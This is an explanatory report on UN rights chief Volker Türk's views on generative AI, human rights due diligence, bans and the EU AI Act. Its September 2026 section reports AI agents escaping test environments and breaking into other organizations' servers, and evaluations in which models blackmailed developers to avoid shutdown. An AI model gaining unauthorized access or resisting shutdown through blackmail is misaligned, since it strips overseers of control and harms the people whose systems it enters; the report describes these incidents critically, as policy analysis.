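# Volker Türk on Generative AI and Human Rights, 2023–2025

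## Who Türk is and what he argues about generative AI

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer who has spent almost his whole career at the United Nations, is the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. He began warning about recent advances in AI in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His main subject since then has been generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. He mostly proposes applying existing rules to it. States have signed human rights treaties, and companies have a set of UN principles on doing business without harming people. Türk wants both to govern AI through its whole lifecycle, from data collection to the system's withdrawal.

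### What a High Commissioner can do

The UN General Assembly created Türk's post, High Commissioner for Human Rights, in December 1993. The decision, published as *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), gives the holder principal responsibility for the UN's human rights work and makes the holder answerable to the Secretary-General. The High Commissioner may make recommendations to UN bodies, take up human rights with any government, advise states that ask for help and coordinate human rights work across the UN, and must report every year. For example, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Türk sent its institutions an open letter with recommendations from his office (OHCHR).

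The 1993 resolution gives Türk no power to bind states or companies, and it obliges him to respect states' sovereignty. The Human Rights Council, the body of 47 elected states where he makes his most prominent speeches, cannot bind states either, as The Next Web noted in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The countries that host the largest AI developers have no obligation to listen to the Council. One of them, the United States, disengaged from it in 2025 under the Trump administration, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

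Türk's first four-year term began on 12 October 2022. In July 2026 the General Assembly gave him a second term, which lasts until 11 October 2030. The vote was 144 to 10, with 13 abstentions, after a bad-tempered debate. UN Press' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights* reports that the Russian delegate argued for an extension of only 81 days, so that the next Secretary-General could choose someone else. Israel's delegate called the office politically motivated, and the American delegate spoke of "classic UN cronyism" and promised consequences.

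These objections are relevant to AI, although none of them was about it. The United States is home to most of the companies Türk wants to influence, and Brunnstrom (2026) reported for Reuters that Washington had threatened to reassess its funding and engagement. CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN’s human rights chief* treats the result as a clear victory that also exposed how much the UN's rights system depends on states' cooperation and money.

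### The law he relies on

Human rights treaties bind states. A state must not violate rights itself, must stop others, including companies, from violating them, and must take steps to fulfil them. A government is therefore directly responsible if it uses a discriminatory system in its courts, and it is also responsible for failing to regulate a company that sells such a system. The two central treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Of the countries developing frontier AI, the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

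Companies are not parties to these treaties. For them there are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They have three parts:

- States have a duty to protect people from abuses by business.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with the harm they are involved in.
- Victims need access to remedy, such as correction, compensation or a review of the decision that hurt them.

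The company's responsibility is an expectation that becomes legally binding only where a national law makes it so, and much of Türk's campaign is asking governments to pass such laws. In November 2025 he complained that some governments were rolling them back, a trend he called "worrying" in UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*.

### His main statements

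- **18 February 2023:** a first public warning about recent advances in AI.
- **12 July 2023:** a speech on the limits of AI, at a side event of the Human Rights Council.
- **November 2023:** an address to a summit on generative AI and human rights in Geneva.
- **February 2024:** a speech on generative AI at Stanford University.
- **July 2025:** a speech in Geneva on the twentieth anniversary of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital policy.
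- **24 November 2025:** the opening speech of the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights.
- **February 2026:** an interview at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **7 September 2026:** a speech to the Human Rights Council that speaks of existential risk.
- **14 September 2026:** an open letter to states and AI developers.

Dawn's *AI poses ‘serious risk’ for human rights, says UN* (2023) quotes Türk's February 2023 warning: "Human agency, human dignity and all human rights are at serious risk." He asked business and governments to develop effective guardrails quickly and promised his office's expertise. He explained his reasoning five months later.

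### July 2023: who should judge the risks

Türk's July speech addressed "what the limits should be on artificial intelligence", in the English wording posted by the privacy blog PogoWasRight. By limits, he meant regulation. *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (2023) contrasts two ways of regulating AI.

One way to regulate generative AI relies on developers to regulate and assess themselves. It sets few detailed rules and focuses on outcomes, leaving developers to identify and reduce risks. Türk objected that this gives the private sector a great deal of responsibility, more than some in it say they want, and leaves large gaps in the rules. He favoured building human rights into every stage of the lifecycle, from collecting and selecting data to designing, developing, deploying and using the resulting models and products.

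The contrast is less sharp than he made it, because a law can sort AI systems by risk and still bind the people who make them. The EU's AI Act does this, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the practices it prohibits. Türk himself wants risks assessed. His disagreement is over who checks the assessment and whether harm to people's rights counts as a risk at all.

His reasons came mostly from harm already under way. AI could strengthen authoritarian governments and improve their tools for surveillance and censorship. Facial recognition could bring mass surveillance to public spaces. Systems that predict future crimes had already, he said, reinforced discrimination and undermined the presumption of innocence. Victims and experts had raised the alarm for years while policymakers and developers moved too slowly, a delay he compared to the world's slow response to climate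 change. Surprisingly little of this is about generative AI, since systems that match faces or score defendants don't produce text or images. Türk opened with ChatGPT and acknowledged that the damage was not confined to generative systems, but the documented cases he could point to in mid-2023 came from an older generation of software.

He drew four demands from this. First, regulation should start from the people whom AI harms or is likely to harm, include women, minorities and marginalized groups in the discussion, and pay special attention to justice, policing, migration, social protection and finance. Second, it should require an assessment of the effects on human rights before, during and after a system's use, along with transparency, independent oversight and access to remedy. States should ban or suspend any technology that cannot operate within human rights law. Third, governments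 should enforce their existing laws on data protection, competition, health and financial markets. Fourth, they should not let the industry persuade them that self-regulation is enough or that companies should define the legal framework, which he thought experience with social media had already shown to be wrong.

Türk ended by tentatively proposing an international advisory body on especially risky technologies. It would publish its deliberations and advise on how to align regulatory standards with human rights and the rule of law. The UN Secretary-General had suggested something similar for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation then being prepared.

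Türk described a body that could only give advice, much like his own office, but supporters understood him to be asking for more. AUDRi's *A global agreement on regulating AI* (2023), a digital rights alliance's statement whose signatories include Amnesty International, credits him with calling for a global agreement convened by the United Nations.

### November 2025: the companies move to the centre

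By November 2025, Türk's main worry had become the technology companies themselves. Two weeks before he opened the business and human rights forum in Geneva on 24 November, he told the news agency AFP that his key concern was the seemingly unbridled power of a small number of them, according to The Sun Daily's *UN rights chief warns of unregulated tech giants’ power* (2025).

At the forum, Türk acknowledged that generative AI had "tremendous promise", but said that when tech giants introduce such technologies, "human rights can be the first casualty". He named privacy, political participation, free expression and work among the rights under threat, and said that generative AI could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster", according to AFP's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025). Geo News' *UN rights chief warns AI could become ‘modern-day Frankenstein's monster'* (2025) applies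 the comparison to AI without regulation.

Legal protection for the four rights Türk names varies by country. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers privacy, political participation and free expression, but not the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers the right to work. A worker in California who loses her job to a chatbot can therefore rely on much less treaty law than a worker in a country that has ratified both.

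Türk also told the forum that exploiting generative AI for purely political or economic benefit "can manipulate, distort and distract". The three verbs name different wrongs. Forged pictures and floods of junk can distort and distract without persuading anybody of anything. Manipulation is harder to pin down, because free expression ordinarily protects open argument. A rights-based rule against it would have to explain what is wrong with a chatbot that announces its purpose and then argues very well. (It might appeal to scale, or to who owns the chatbot, which is where Türk's worry about concentrated power comes in.)

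### September 2026: loss of control

Türk's ranking of the dangers had hardly changed by early 2026. When Sharma (2026) asked him about the biggest human rights risks, in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, he began with inequity, bias and discrimination. He used the image of Frankenstein's monster again, this time for a creation that its maker no longer controls. Yet his example was hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which people wrote and social media platforms spread.

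Seven months later, he warned of a literal loss of control. In *HRC 63*, the opening speech of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session, Türk (2026) said advanced AI might be an "existential risk to humanity", a fear he said he shared with "industry insiders". He said an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers so that they don't turn it off, "is AI that is too powerful".

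He called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, along with independent verification and closer security cooperation within the industry. He also returned to his earlier themes of jobs, democracy, the environment, and a "handful of men" with almost unlimited power over AI. He did not name the men or any company.

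He also did not explain how the catastrophe might come about. His spokesperson gave a partial explanation, telling Reuters that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of the platform's servers and gained full access to one (Euronews, 2026). According to Gizmodo, Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The blackmail, by contrast, appeared in evaluations that more than one laboratory published, according to The Next Web.

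The open letter followed a week later. In it, Türk wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He asked countries that host frontier companies to make those companies report serious incidents, to verify what their systems can do, and to mandate human rights due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harm to people's rights. He urged China and the United States to align their approaches so that competition between them would not become a race to the bottom. He also welcomed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies pace their progress to leave time for safeguards, but he wanted governments to act as well.

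### From present harms to catastrophic ones

Türk's 2026 position is largely his 2023 position, stated more forcefully. He still distrusts self-regulation, wants outsiders to check the companies, and thinks delay serves the powerful. In 2023, the dangers he described always involved someone using AI on other people, such as a police force, a welfare office, or a censor. In September 2026, he added a different type of danger, in which the AI system itself is part of the problem.

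The July incidents probably explain much of the shift, since they happened between the New Delhi interview and the September speech. According to The Next Web, the argument for red lines, once based on extrapolation, now rests partly on incident reports. Commentators had connected existential risk with human rights long before then. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, appeared 16 days after Türk's July 2023 speech, which did not mention AI threatening humanity's survival.

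Part of the old argument extends easily to the new danger. States have a duty to protect life, even when the threat is unusual or affects everyone at once. The UN Guiding Principles ask companies to deal first with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable, and a catastrophe fits that description well. Türk links the two kinds of harm in this way in the Global Issues report, where he lists life, food, privacy, health and security as rights under threat and says that the impact on human rights should be the main measure of AI's risks.

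The lifecycle approach also covers risks that arise during development, which Türk's favourite comparison misses. In New Delhi he likened AI to medicines, which undergo long testing before they go on sale. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing, so an assessment that began only when the product was ready for the market would have come too late.

Other parts of Türk's argument are hard to apply to the risk of human extinction. His 2023 method starts by listening to the people whom AI harms, and a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to consult. Remedy, one of the three parts of the UN Guiding Principles, would be impossible after an extinction. The evidence is also harder to assess. An investigator can document discrimination by a policing system case by case. The July incidents show that AI agents can get out of a test environment and into other people's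 computers, which is alarming, but concluding from them that AI could end humanity depends on forecasts that human rights law provides no way to check.

Türk relied on industry insiders for that step, though he had told governments not to accept the industry's assurances. This is more defensible than it looks, because a company's admission that its product may be dangerous usually deserves more belief than a promise that it is safe. But companies can also profit from describing their products as immensely powerful, which is one more reason for the independent verification he asks for.

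The hardest problem is deciding which AI systems are "too powerful", because that depends on what a system can do, while human rights law covers what states and companies do to people. According to The Next Web, Europe's binding prohibitions all concern the application of AI to people, and none concerns what a system may be capable of. A rights treaty can require a government to protect its population from a system that is too powerful, but it can't establish how to recognize one. Türk needs engineers and an agreed test for that.

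Türk still makes the older argument. In Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026), from 19 November, he warned that AI may sound futuristic but is underneath an age-old story about power.

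## How companies and states are asked to assess the risks

In July 2023, Türk asked for an assessment of AI's effects on human rights before, during and after its use, but did not explain how to carry one out. His office offered a method that November at a Generative AI Summit in Geneva, hosted by the B-Tech Project, the OHCHR team that applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies. The summit aimed to define what human rights due diligence means when a company puts AI into practice, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit* (2023).

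Türk told the summit on 30 November that generative AI was "a paradox of progress" that could help with some of humanity's hardest problems but also undermine dignity and rights. Many governments and organizations were already drafting policies, but he found that these were mostly inconsistent and often paid too little attention to human rights, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024). He recommended the UN Guiding Principles and similar guidelines from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. He conceded that these might not be enough without laws and international agreements, as Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance* reports.

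That was a large concession, because the papers B-Tech presented at the summit rest on the UN Guiding Principles. The three papers, based on six months of research and consultation, advise on developing and deploying generative AI responsibly, classify the human rights at risk, and outline what companies already do. UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) particularly emphasizes the developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. If those developers do thorough due diligence, everyone further along the chain can use the results. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model can't inspect the training data, so it depends on what the developer looked for and is willing to disclose.

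### Ten rights at risk

B-Tech's taxonomy sorts the harms of generative AI under ten headings:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- privacy
- the right to own property
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- the right to take part in public affairs
- the right to work and to gain a living
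- the rights of the child
- the rights to culture, art and science

Discrimination can enter a model through its training data, which Türk said almost inevitably contains "hateful and discriminatory ideas", according to The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024). Generative AI was also used early on to violate children's rights. Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024) describes an explosion of AI-generated child sexual abuse material within a year of ChatGPT's release, and attributes it to freely available tools. Companies put the right to work at risk when they replace writers and illustrators with software, a concern Türk raises in Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner urges human rights-centric approach to mitigate risks*.

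Elections fall under two headings, public affairs and access to information. Türk worried about propaganda that is cheap to produce. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event, thought AI might do more harm to true information, because anyone caught on camera can now dismiss the recording as fake.

B-Tech argues for using human rights, even though companies already promise "safe" or "ethical" AI, because rights point to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, come with agreed norms for judging those harms, and give engineers, officials and campaigners a common language. "Safe" doesn't specify who is safe or from what. At a panel in June 2025, Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of the advocacy group Women@TheTable called ethical principles "very a la carte" and said that everybody has agreed to human rights law, according to Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human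 Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025).

"Everybody" is a slight overstatement. The right to own property, for example, is in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 but in neither of the two central treaties. Still, a company that says it respects privacy has committed itself to something that courts and UN bodies have spent decades defining, unlike a company that only says it is ethical.

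### Four steps and a remedy

The taxonomy tells a company where to look for harm. Human rights due diligence is the procedure for dealing with what it finds. Under the UN Guiding Principles it has four steps, which the company repeats for as long as the product exists:

1. Identify and assess. The company works out whom its product could hurt, including people who have never used it, and consults them or organizations that can speak for them. This is the human rights impact assessment.
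2. Act. The company gives someone the authority and the money to prevent or reduce the harm. If the company causes the harm, it must stop. If it contributes, it must end its contribution and use its influence over the others involved. If it is linked to the harm only through a customer, it must use what influence it has over that customer, and consider cutting the customer off if that fails.
3. Track. The company checks whether its measures work, using both numbers and the experience of the people affected.
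4. Report. The company publishes enough for outsiders to judge its response. States should encourage such reporting and, where appropriate, require it, as OHCHR reminded the UN Human Rights Council in 2022.

A company that has caused or contributed to a harm must also provide a remedy. To do so, it needs a complaints channel that victims can find and have some reason to trust.

Most companies can't fix everything at once, so they have to rank the harms by severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can put it right. Any one of these can make a harm severe. Wrongly imprisoning one person is severe, and so is a small loss of privacy for a hundred million people. Likelihood matters too, but a severe harm stays near the top of the list even if it is unlikely.

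Human rights due diligence counts harm to people in full, whereas ordinary corporate risk management considers only risks to the company. A harm to poor people in a distant market therefore counts in due diligence even if they will never sue or be interviewed by a journalist, and the company itself faces almost no risk.

### An invented example

In a fictional example, a company's image generator handles 10 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 produces a sexualised image of a real person. That makes 100 such images a day. The company installs a filter that stops 90% of them, but 10 a day still get through, or 3,650 a year.

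Only one request in a million now goes wrong in this way, but the assessment is about the people in the pictures. The harm to each of them is grave, and it is close to irreversible because copies spread and nobody can recall them all. There are few victims compared with users, but this does little to lower the ranking when the other two measures are so high. The problem also grows as the business does, so if requests double and the filter stays the same, 20 images a day get through.

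The company therefore has to do more. Its filter would have to stop 99% to cut the number of images from ten a day to one. The company might do better to refuse all requests to undress people in uploaded photographs, or to remove sexual images from the training data so that the model is worse at producing them.

Tracking is hard because the filter's log records the 90 images it stopped but not the 10 it missed. To find the rest, the company has to check a sample of the pictures it let through and take complaints from people who may not know which product made the image. It owes these people remedy because, although a user typed the request, the company's model generated the picture, so the company at least contributed to the harm. It can delete the image, block attempts to make it again, help the victim get copies taken down, and pay compensation.

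If the filter also refuses one harmless request in 1,000, it will wrongly refuse about 10,000 requests a day to stop 90 abusive images. Some of those refusals will affect artists and satirists, who have a right to free expression. The severity test helps with this trade-off because someone wrongly refused can rephrase the request or appeal, while the woman in a fake sexual image has no comparable remedy. If the wrongful refusals fell mostly on one group, such as health educators, the company would have to reassess the filter. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide by BSR, a consultancy that supported the B-Tech work, has a section on such trade-offs.

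The work changes over the AI lifecycle. For the fictional image generator it might look like this:

| Stage | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Design | Decides whether the product should depict real people at all, after consulting people whom fake sexual images have hurt |
| Data collection and training | Removes abusive and sexual images from the data |
| Testing | Hires people to try to get forbidden images out of the model, and measures how many the filter misses |
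| Deployment | Starts with a limited release and checks the business customers who will build the model into their own apps |
| Use | Samples the output, counts complaints, and repeats the assessment after every major change |
| Withdrawal | Keeps the complaints channel open, because the images outlast the product |

Addressing human rights risks at the design stage costs the least and probably does the most good. If a company first considers them a week before launch, filtering is the only option left.

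The UN Guiding Principles don't set an acceptable number of such images per day. Under the Principles, the company should keep reducing the harm and explain itself in public, and it may have to withdraw the feature if it can't reduce the harm enough. There is no agreement on what "enough" means. The June 2025 panel listed the lack of a standard assessment method and of agreed thresholds for action among the unsolved problems.

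### February 2024: Türk in Silicon Valley

Türk made his first official visit to San Francisco and Silicon Valley in February 2024, where he met investors and senior people from technology companies, according to Open Austria's *United Nations Human Rights High Commissioner visits San Francisco and Silicon Valley*. He told them that their products can do real harm and that preventing it is their job. He said they should already be making sure that their products comply with the UN Guiding Principles, without waiting for new regulation, according to Axios' *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers* (2024).

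As Türk said, the principles make no exception for new technology. They have applied to every business, whatever its size or industry, since 2011. At Stanford on 14 February, he said that "companies and countries have largely failed" to uphold human rights in developing AI.

Alex Walden, Google's global head of human rights, replied on the same panel that many companies, including Google, do apply the UN Guiding Principles. She and Türk could both be right, because a company can have a human rights team, a policy and a complaints form while its products still harm people. The invented company above follows every step and still produces ten abusive images a day.

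Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective, said private companies were "doing the work" because governments had not regulated, and he also wanted civil society to have a say. Peggy Hicks, a director in Türk's office, objected that the discussion focused too much on rich, English-speaking countries. She added that the UN had been raising concerns about AI in policing and national security since well before generative AI and had "yet to make progress".

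### Voluntary principles and paperwork

The obvious objection to Türk's message is that the UN Guiding Principles do not bind companies. A company may even gain by ignoring them if its competitors spend months on assessments.

Some countries have written parts of them into law. The law firm Freshfields lists the EU's AI Act, an EU directive on supply chain due diligence, and national supply chain laws, all of which impose binding duties that cover some AI risks. This progress can be reversed, as Türk complained in November 2025. His response at that year's forum was a modest one, a helpdesk to advise on business and human rights, according to CoinGeek.

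In February 2026 the OECD published due diligence guidance for AI companies. The OECD calls it the first such guidance that governments have agreed on internationally, and says that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. The members include the United States, which had by then disengaged from the Human Rights Council, so American companies have a version of Türk's method that their own government supports. But it is only guidance. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the practical actions for each step but was disappointed that the final text fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

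By 2026 Türk was asking for human rights due diligence on AI to be compulsory. On 1 April, the date given in the draft outcome statement (GANHRI, 2026), he spoke in Geneva to the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, whose members are independent public bodies that monitor human rights in their own countries. He asked them to document harm from digital technologies and use the evidence to demand accountability under existing laws. He also wanted them to campaign for "mandatory human rights due diligence" whenever anyone designs, develops or deploys an AI system, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. The request suited this audience because these institutions can lobby a parliament in a way that a UN official in Geneva can't. In September he made the same demand of governments in his open letter.

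A binding law would answer the first objection but make a second more pressing, which is that an assessment can become a formality. A company can commission one after deciding to launch a product, define the product narrowly, consult two friendly organizations, and file the result. A legal duty would lead to many more assessments, and some companies would surely do the minimum.

Companies' accounts of their own practice are only moderately reassuring. At the June 2025 panel, Walden said that Google's board reviews human rights risks, that a dedicated programme puts the company's commitments into practice, and that the company tests its models by attacking them. She added that this "doesn't mean that we're doing it perfectly". Elina Thorström of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications group, described a single assessment that covers human rights, security, privacy and data governance. Combining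 them is sensible, because engineers are more likely to take part in one review than in four. But both speakers described only process. A list of products that companies changed or stopped because of an assessment would be better evidence, though the UN Guiding Principles don't oblige any company to publish one.

Contrary to Türk's position, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in India suggested at the panel that weak enforcement may make companies more honest in their assessments, because they are readier to write down a problem if doing so doesn't automatically bring a penalty. This is plausible, but it is a stronger argument against punishing companies for what they find than against requiring assessments. A law could require the assessment and penalise companies that skip it or ignore its results, but not those that report a problem and fix it. Companies would still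 have a reason to write cautiously if they knew journalists would read their published assessments. An independent auditor with access to the company's records would help with that.

At the same session, Richard Ringfield of BSR said that many of AI's biggest effects will be on society as a whole, for example on education and employment, and that a method built around individual rights may miss them. If every student in a country learns to write with the same chatbot, it is hard to identify a particular person whose rights have been violated. Kakkar replied that lawyers are already extending some rights, including privacy, to groups.

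### June 2026: what states should do

Most of this work was about companies, although governments are among the most important users of AI and the treaties bind them directly. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a panel of independent experts, reported on governments and businesses that buy AI from others. It found that states mostly buy and use AI without safeguards such as human rights impact assessments. Sanchez-Graells lists this among the report's key findings in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*.

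OHCHR addressed states' own duties in a report published on 18 June 2026 and submitted to the Human Rights Council's 62nd session. It started from the premise that these duties had received comparatively little attention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. When a government uses AI to pay benefits, guard a border or choose military targets, it can't leave the risk assessment to the supplier. It must also regulate the private companies involved, including developers, data brokers and infrastructure owners.

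OHCHR wants due diligence to catch harms that are collective or build up over time, which partly answers Ringfield. Imagine a welfare office whose software wrongly flags a few claims a week for fraud. Each mistake looks isolated, and a caseworker corrects some. Only someone who adds up a year of cases would notice that most came from one immigrant neighbourhood. A single check before launch would miss this pattern, so OHCHR says states should not treat assessment as a one-off exercise, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

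The report emphasizes public procurement. Public administrations get much of their AI through contracts with private companies, and the rules for those contracts often contain no binding human rights standards. OHCHR recommends an independent impact assessment, continued monitoring, and contract terms that hold the supplier accountable. This may be the most practical idea in the report, because a government can refuse to sign the contract, which gives it a power over the supplier that the UN lacks.

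Other recommendations would open AI use to outside scrutiny. Governments should keep public registers of the AI systems they use and publish their impact assessments. People should be able to contest a decision that AI helped make and have a human review it, and suppliers should not be able to prevent this through excessive claims to trade secrecy. For high-risk uses, OHCHR wants supervisory authorities with powers to investigate and order independent audits, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

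These measures do more to keep assessments from becoming mere paperwork than anything in the UN Guiding Principles, because they don't rely on the good faith of whoever wrote the assessment, but they do need governments to cooperate honestly. A state that uses AI to watch its critics is unlikely to publish an honest account of that use or to fund a body that would investigate it. The Council can't force it to do either, and the national security exceptions that Hicks criticized in 2024 cover many of the systems that most need an audit.

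If an assessment finds a serious risk that a government can't effectively reduce, OHCHR says the government should not deploy the system, or should prohibit the use altogether. OHCHR thinks such risks are most likely to arise in law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare and the military.

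## Which uses he wants banned or restricted

Türk mostly asks for assessments, but since his July 2023 speech he has also wanted some uses of AI banned. The rule for choosing them predates ChatGPT and comes from OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report to the Human Rights Council under his predecessor, Michelle Bachelet.

### The test for bans and moratoria

Under OHCHR's rule, the law should be stricter the more a use of AI endangers human rights. There are two measures for the worst cases:

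- A ban, for a use that cannot comply with human rights law. OHCHR's examples are governments that give citizens social scores and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds.
- A moratorium, which suspends the sale and use of a high-risk system until adequate safeguards exist. OHCHR wants one for live facial recognition in public places.

A moratorium shifts the burden of proof to the police, who have to show that facial recognition meets privacy standards and has no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination before they can use it in public. Without one, critics have to prove the harm, which is hard if the police won't discuss the system.

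For less dangerous uses, OHCHR wants compulsory human supervision wherever harm to rights is likely. Türk said in Geneva in July 2026 that this requires an identified person with the competence, time, independence and power to change or stop the system. The source for his remarks is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

To decide whether a use complies with human rights law, OHCHR applies four tests that lawyers already use for interference with privacy:

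- **Legality:** a law permits the interference and specifies the circumstances in detail.
- **Legitimate aim:** the state is pursuing a purpose that human rights law accepts.
- **Necessity:** the measure can achieve the aim, and nothing less intrusive would work as well.
- **Proportionality:** the aim is important enough to justify the harm, including the combined effect of any surveillance already in place.

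The measure also must not discriminate or destroy the essence of the right. OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) applies the same four tests to restrictions on online speech.

Courts can apply these tests without a special law on AI. OHCHR cites a Dutch court that banned a system for detecting welfare fraud because it infringed the right to privacy. The system let authorities combine records on work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance that they had kept separate, and it targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods.

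### A camera in a public square

In a hypothetical example, police run live facial recognition in a square that 50,000 people cross every day. The software compares each face with a list of wanted people. In one day, it spots four of the five wanted people who cross, but it also wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, or about 50 people. About 50 of the 54 alerts are therefore false.

The legality test requires a law that specifies who can go on the list, who approves each operation and how long officers may keep the images. A general power to prevent crime is too vague. The operation also needs a legitimate aim, such as finding a murder suspect. Recording who attends an opposition rally doesn't qualify. The operation isn't necessary if the police know the suspect's address and could look for him there.

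Whether using the cameras is proportionate depends on the purpose and how long they run. A few false alerts may be acceptable if police switch the cameras on for two hours near where a witness last saw an abducted child. Running them all year to catch pickpockets would produce more than 18,000 false alerts, at 50 a day. If 30 of those 50 people come from a minority that makes up a fifth of the crowd, the system also has a discrimination problem.

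OHCHR argues that tracking people in public discourages them from speaking, meeting and moving freely, even if the police never stop them. Its follow-up report, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022), told states to limit public surveillance to specific places and times, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

The search for the child suggests that some live facial recognition could pass all four tests. Türk took a harder line in 2023, when he called police scanning of crowds "indiscriminate" and its risks unacceptable. In his view, the scan itself causes much of the harm, because the camera has to examine 50,000 faces to look for five. Deleting the other faces within a second, a safeguard a police chief might cite, helps only if people can check that the deletion happens and that the list of people sought stays short.

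### The letter to the European Union

Türk made that criticism in a letter to the EU's institutions on 8 November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules when most regulators were issuing ethics guidelines and other non-binding advice. Türk expected the law to influence regulation around the world (*Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*, 2023).

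The table compares his demands with the law as adopted, European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024).

| What Türk asked for | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge risk by harm to human rights, not only by technical safety | 6 | Met |
| Don't let companies take their own systems out of the high-risk category | 6 | Refused, with some safeguards |
| Strictly limit live facial recognition | 5 | Partly met |
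| Ban the use of biometric data to sort people by skin colour, gender or other protected traits | 5 | Partly met |
| Ban systems that infer emotions | 5 | Partly met |
| Ban the prediction of crimes by individuals | 5 | Partly met |
| Ban untargeted scraping of faces | 5 | Met |
| Require comprehensive impact assessments | 27 | Partly met |
| Open up the setting of technical standards | 40 | Partly met |
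| No blanket exemption for national security | 2 | Refused |

The clearest success is the ban on using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or CCTV. The other bans have exceptions, mostly for the police.

Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border guards may. Yet in 2021 OHCHR was worried about police use, such as in street stops and interrogations. It cited research showing that facial expressions are only weakly associated with emotions and vary between cultures. A tool that can't reliably infer emotions should fail the necessity test wherever it is used.

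The ban on predicting crimes applies only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it does not cover software that also uses facts about actual criminal activity. The ban on sorting people by biometric data covers race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, among other things, but not gender, which Türk had named.

The Act's rules on live facial recognition follow the four tests fairly closely. Police may use it in public only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. They could use it to look for the abducted child, but not for pickpockets. The country must first pass a law permitting such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must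 request it within 24 hours. The European Parliament, whose position Türk had welcomed, wanted a full ban on live use.

Türk warned that letting companies classify their own systems would create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement, but the Act lets them do so. A company may decide that its system poses no significant risk if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The company must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

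The European Commission later proposed dropping the registration. Parliament and the EU's governments restored it but wanted to leave some information out of the database, including the company's reason for exempting itself. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter published by a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would complicate oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the information out anyway. National authorities can still ask for the company's full assessment, but the public can't read even a summary of its grounds.

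Türk wanted public and private users of AI to assess its effects on rights, and to involve affected people and independent authorities in the assessment. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires an assessment from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to choose whom to hire is exempt. Those covered must notify a regulator of the results, but they don't have to consult the people affected.

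A company that follows an official technical standard under the Act is presumed to comply with the law, so the engineers who write the standard decide much of what the law means in practice. Türk asked for free access to the standards and the documents behind them, oversight by courts, and money for groups that can't afford to take part. Article 40 calls for balanced representation and effective participation, but guarantees none of the three things he asked for.

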